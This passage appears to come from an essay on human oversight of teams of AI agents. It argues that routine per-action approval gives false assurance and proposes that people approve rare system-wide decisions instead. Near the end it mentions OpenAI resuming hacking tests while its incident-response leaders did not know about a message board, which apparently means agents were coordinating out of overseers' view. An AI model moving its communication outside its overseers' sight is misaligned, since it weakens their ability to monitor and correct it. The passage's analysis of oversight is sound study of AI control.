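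Few of these conditions hold for someone who approves hundreds of routine actions a day. Each refusal causes a delay, most requests are harmless, and the reviewer sees only a fragment of what the agents are doing. Approval can then make matters worse, because other people assume someone has checked. The teams of programming agents had a similar problem, which eased when one agent was named safety lead and could change any part of the program. A human reviewer likewise needs to see the whole system and be able to act on what they see.

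This suggests that organisations should ask for approval less often, and on decisions about the whole group of agents, such as whether to give them a shared store or restart a test after an outage. Such decisions are rare. If there were ten a day and each took an hour, two people could handle them, however many agents were running. OpenAI made such a decision when it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It had the time and authority to wait, but its incident-response leaders had not heard about the message board.
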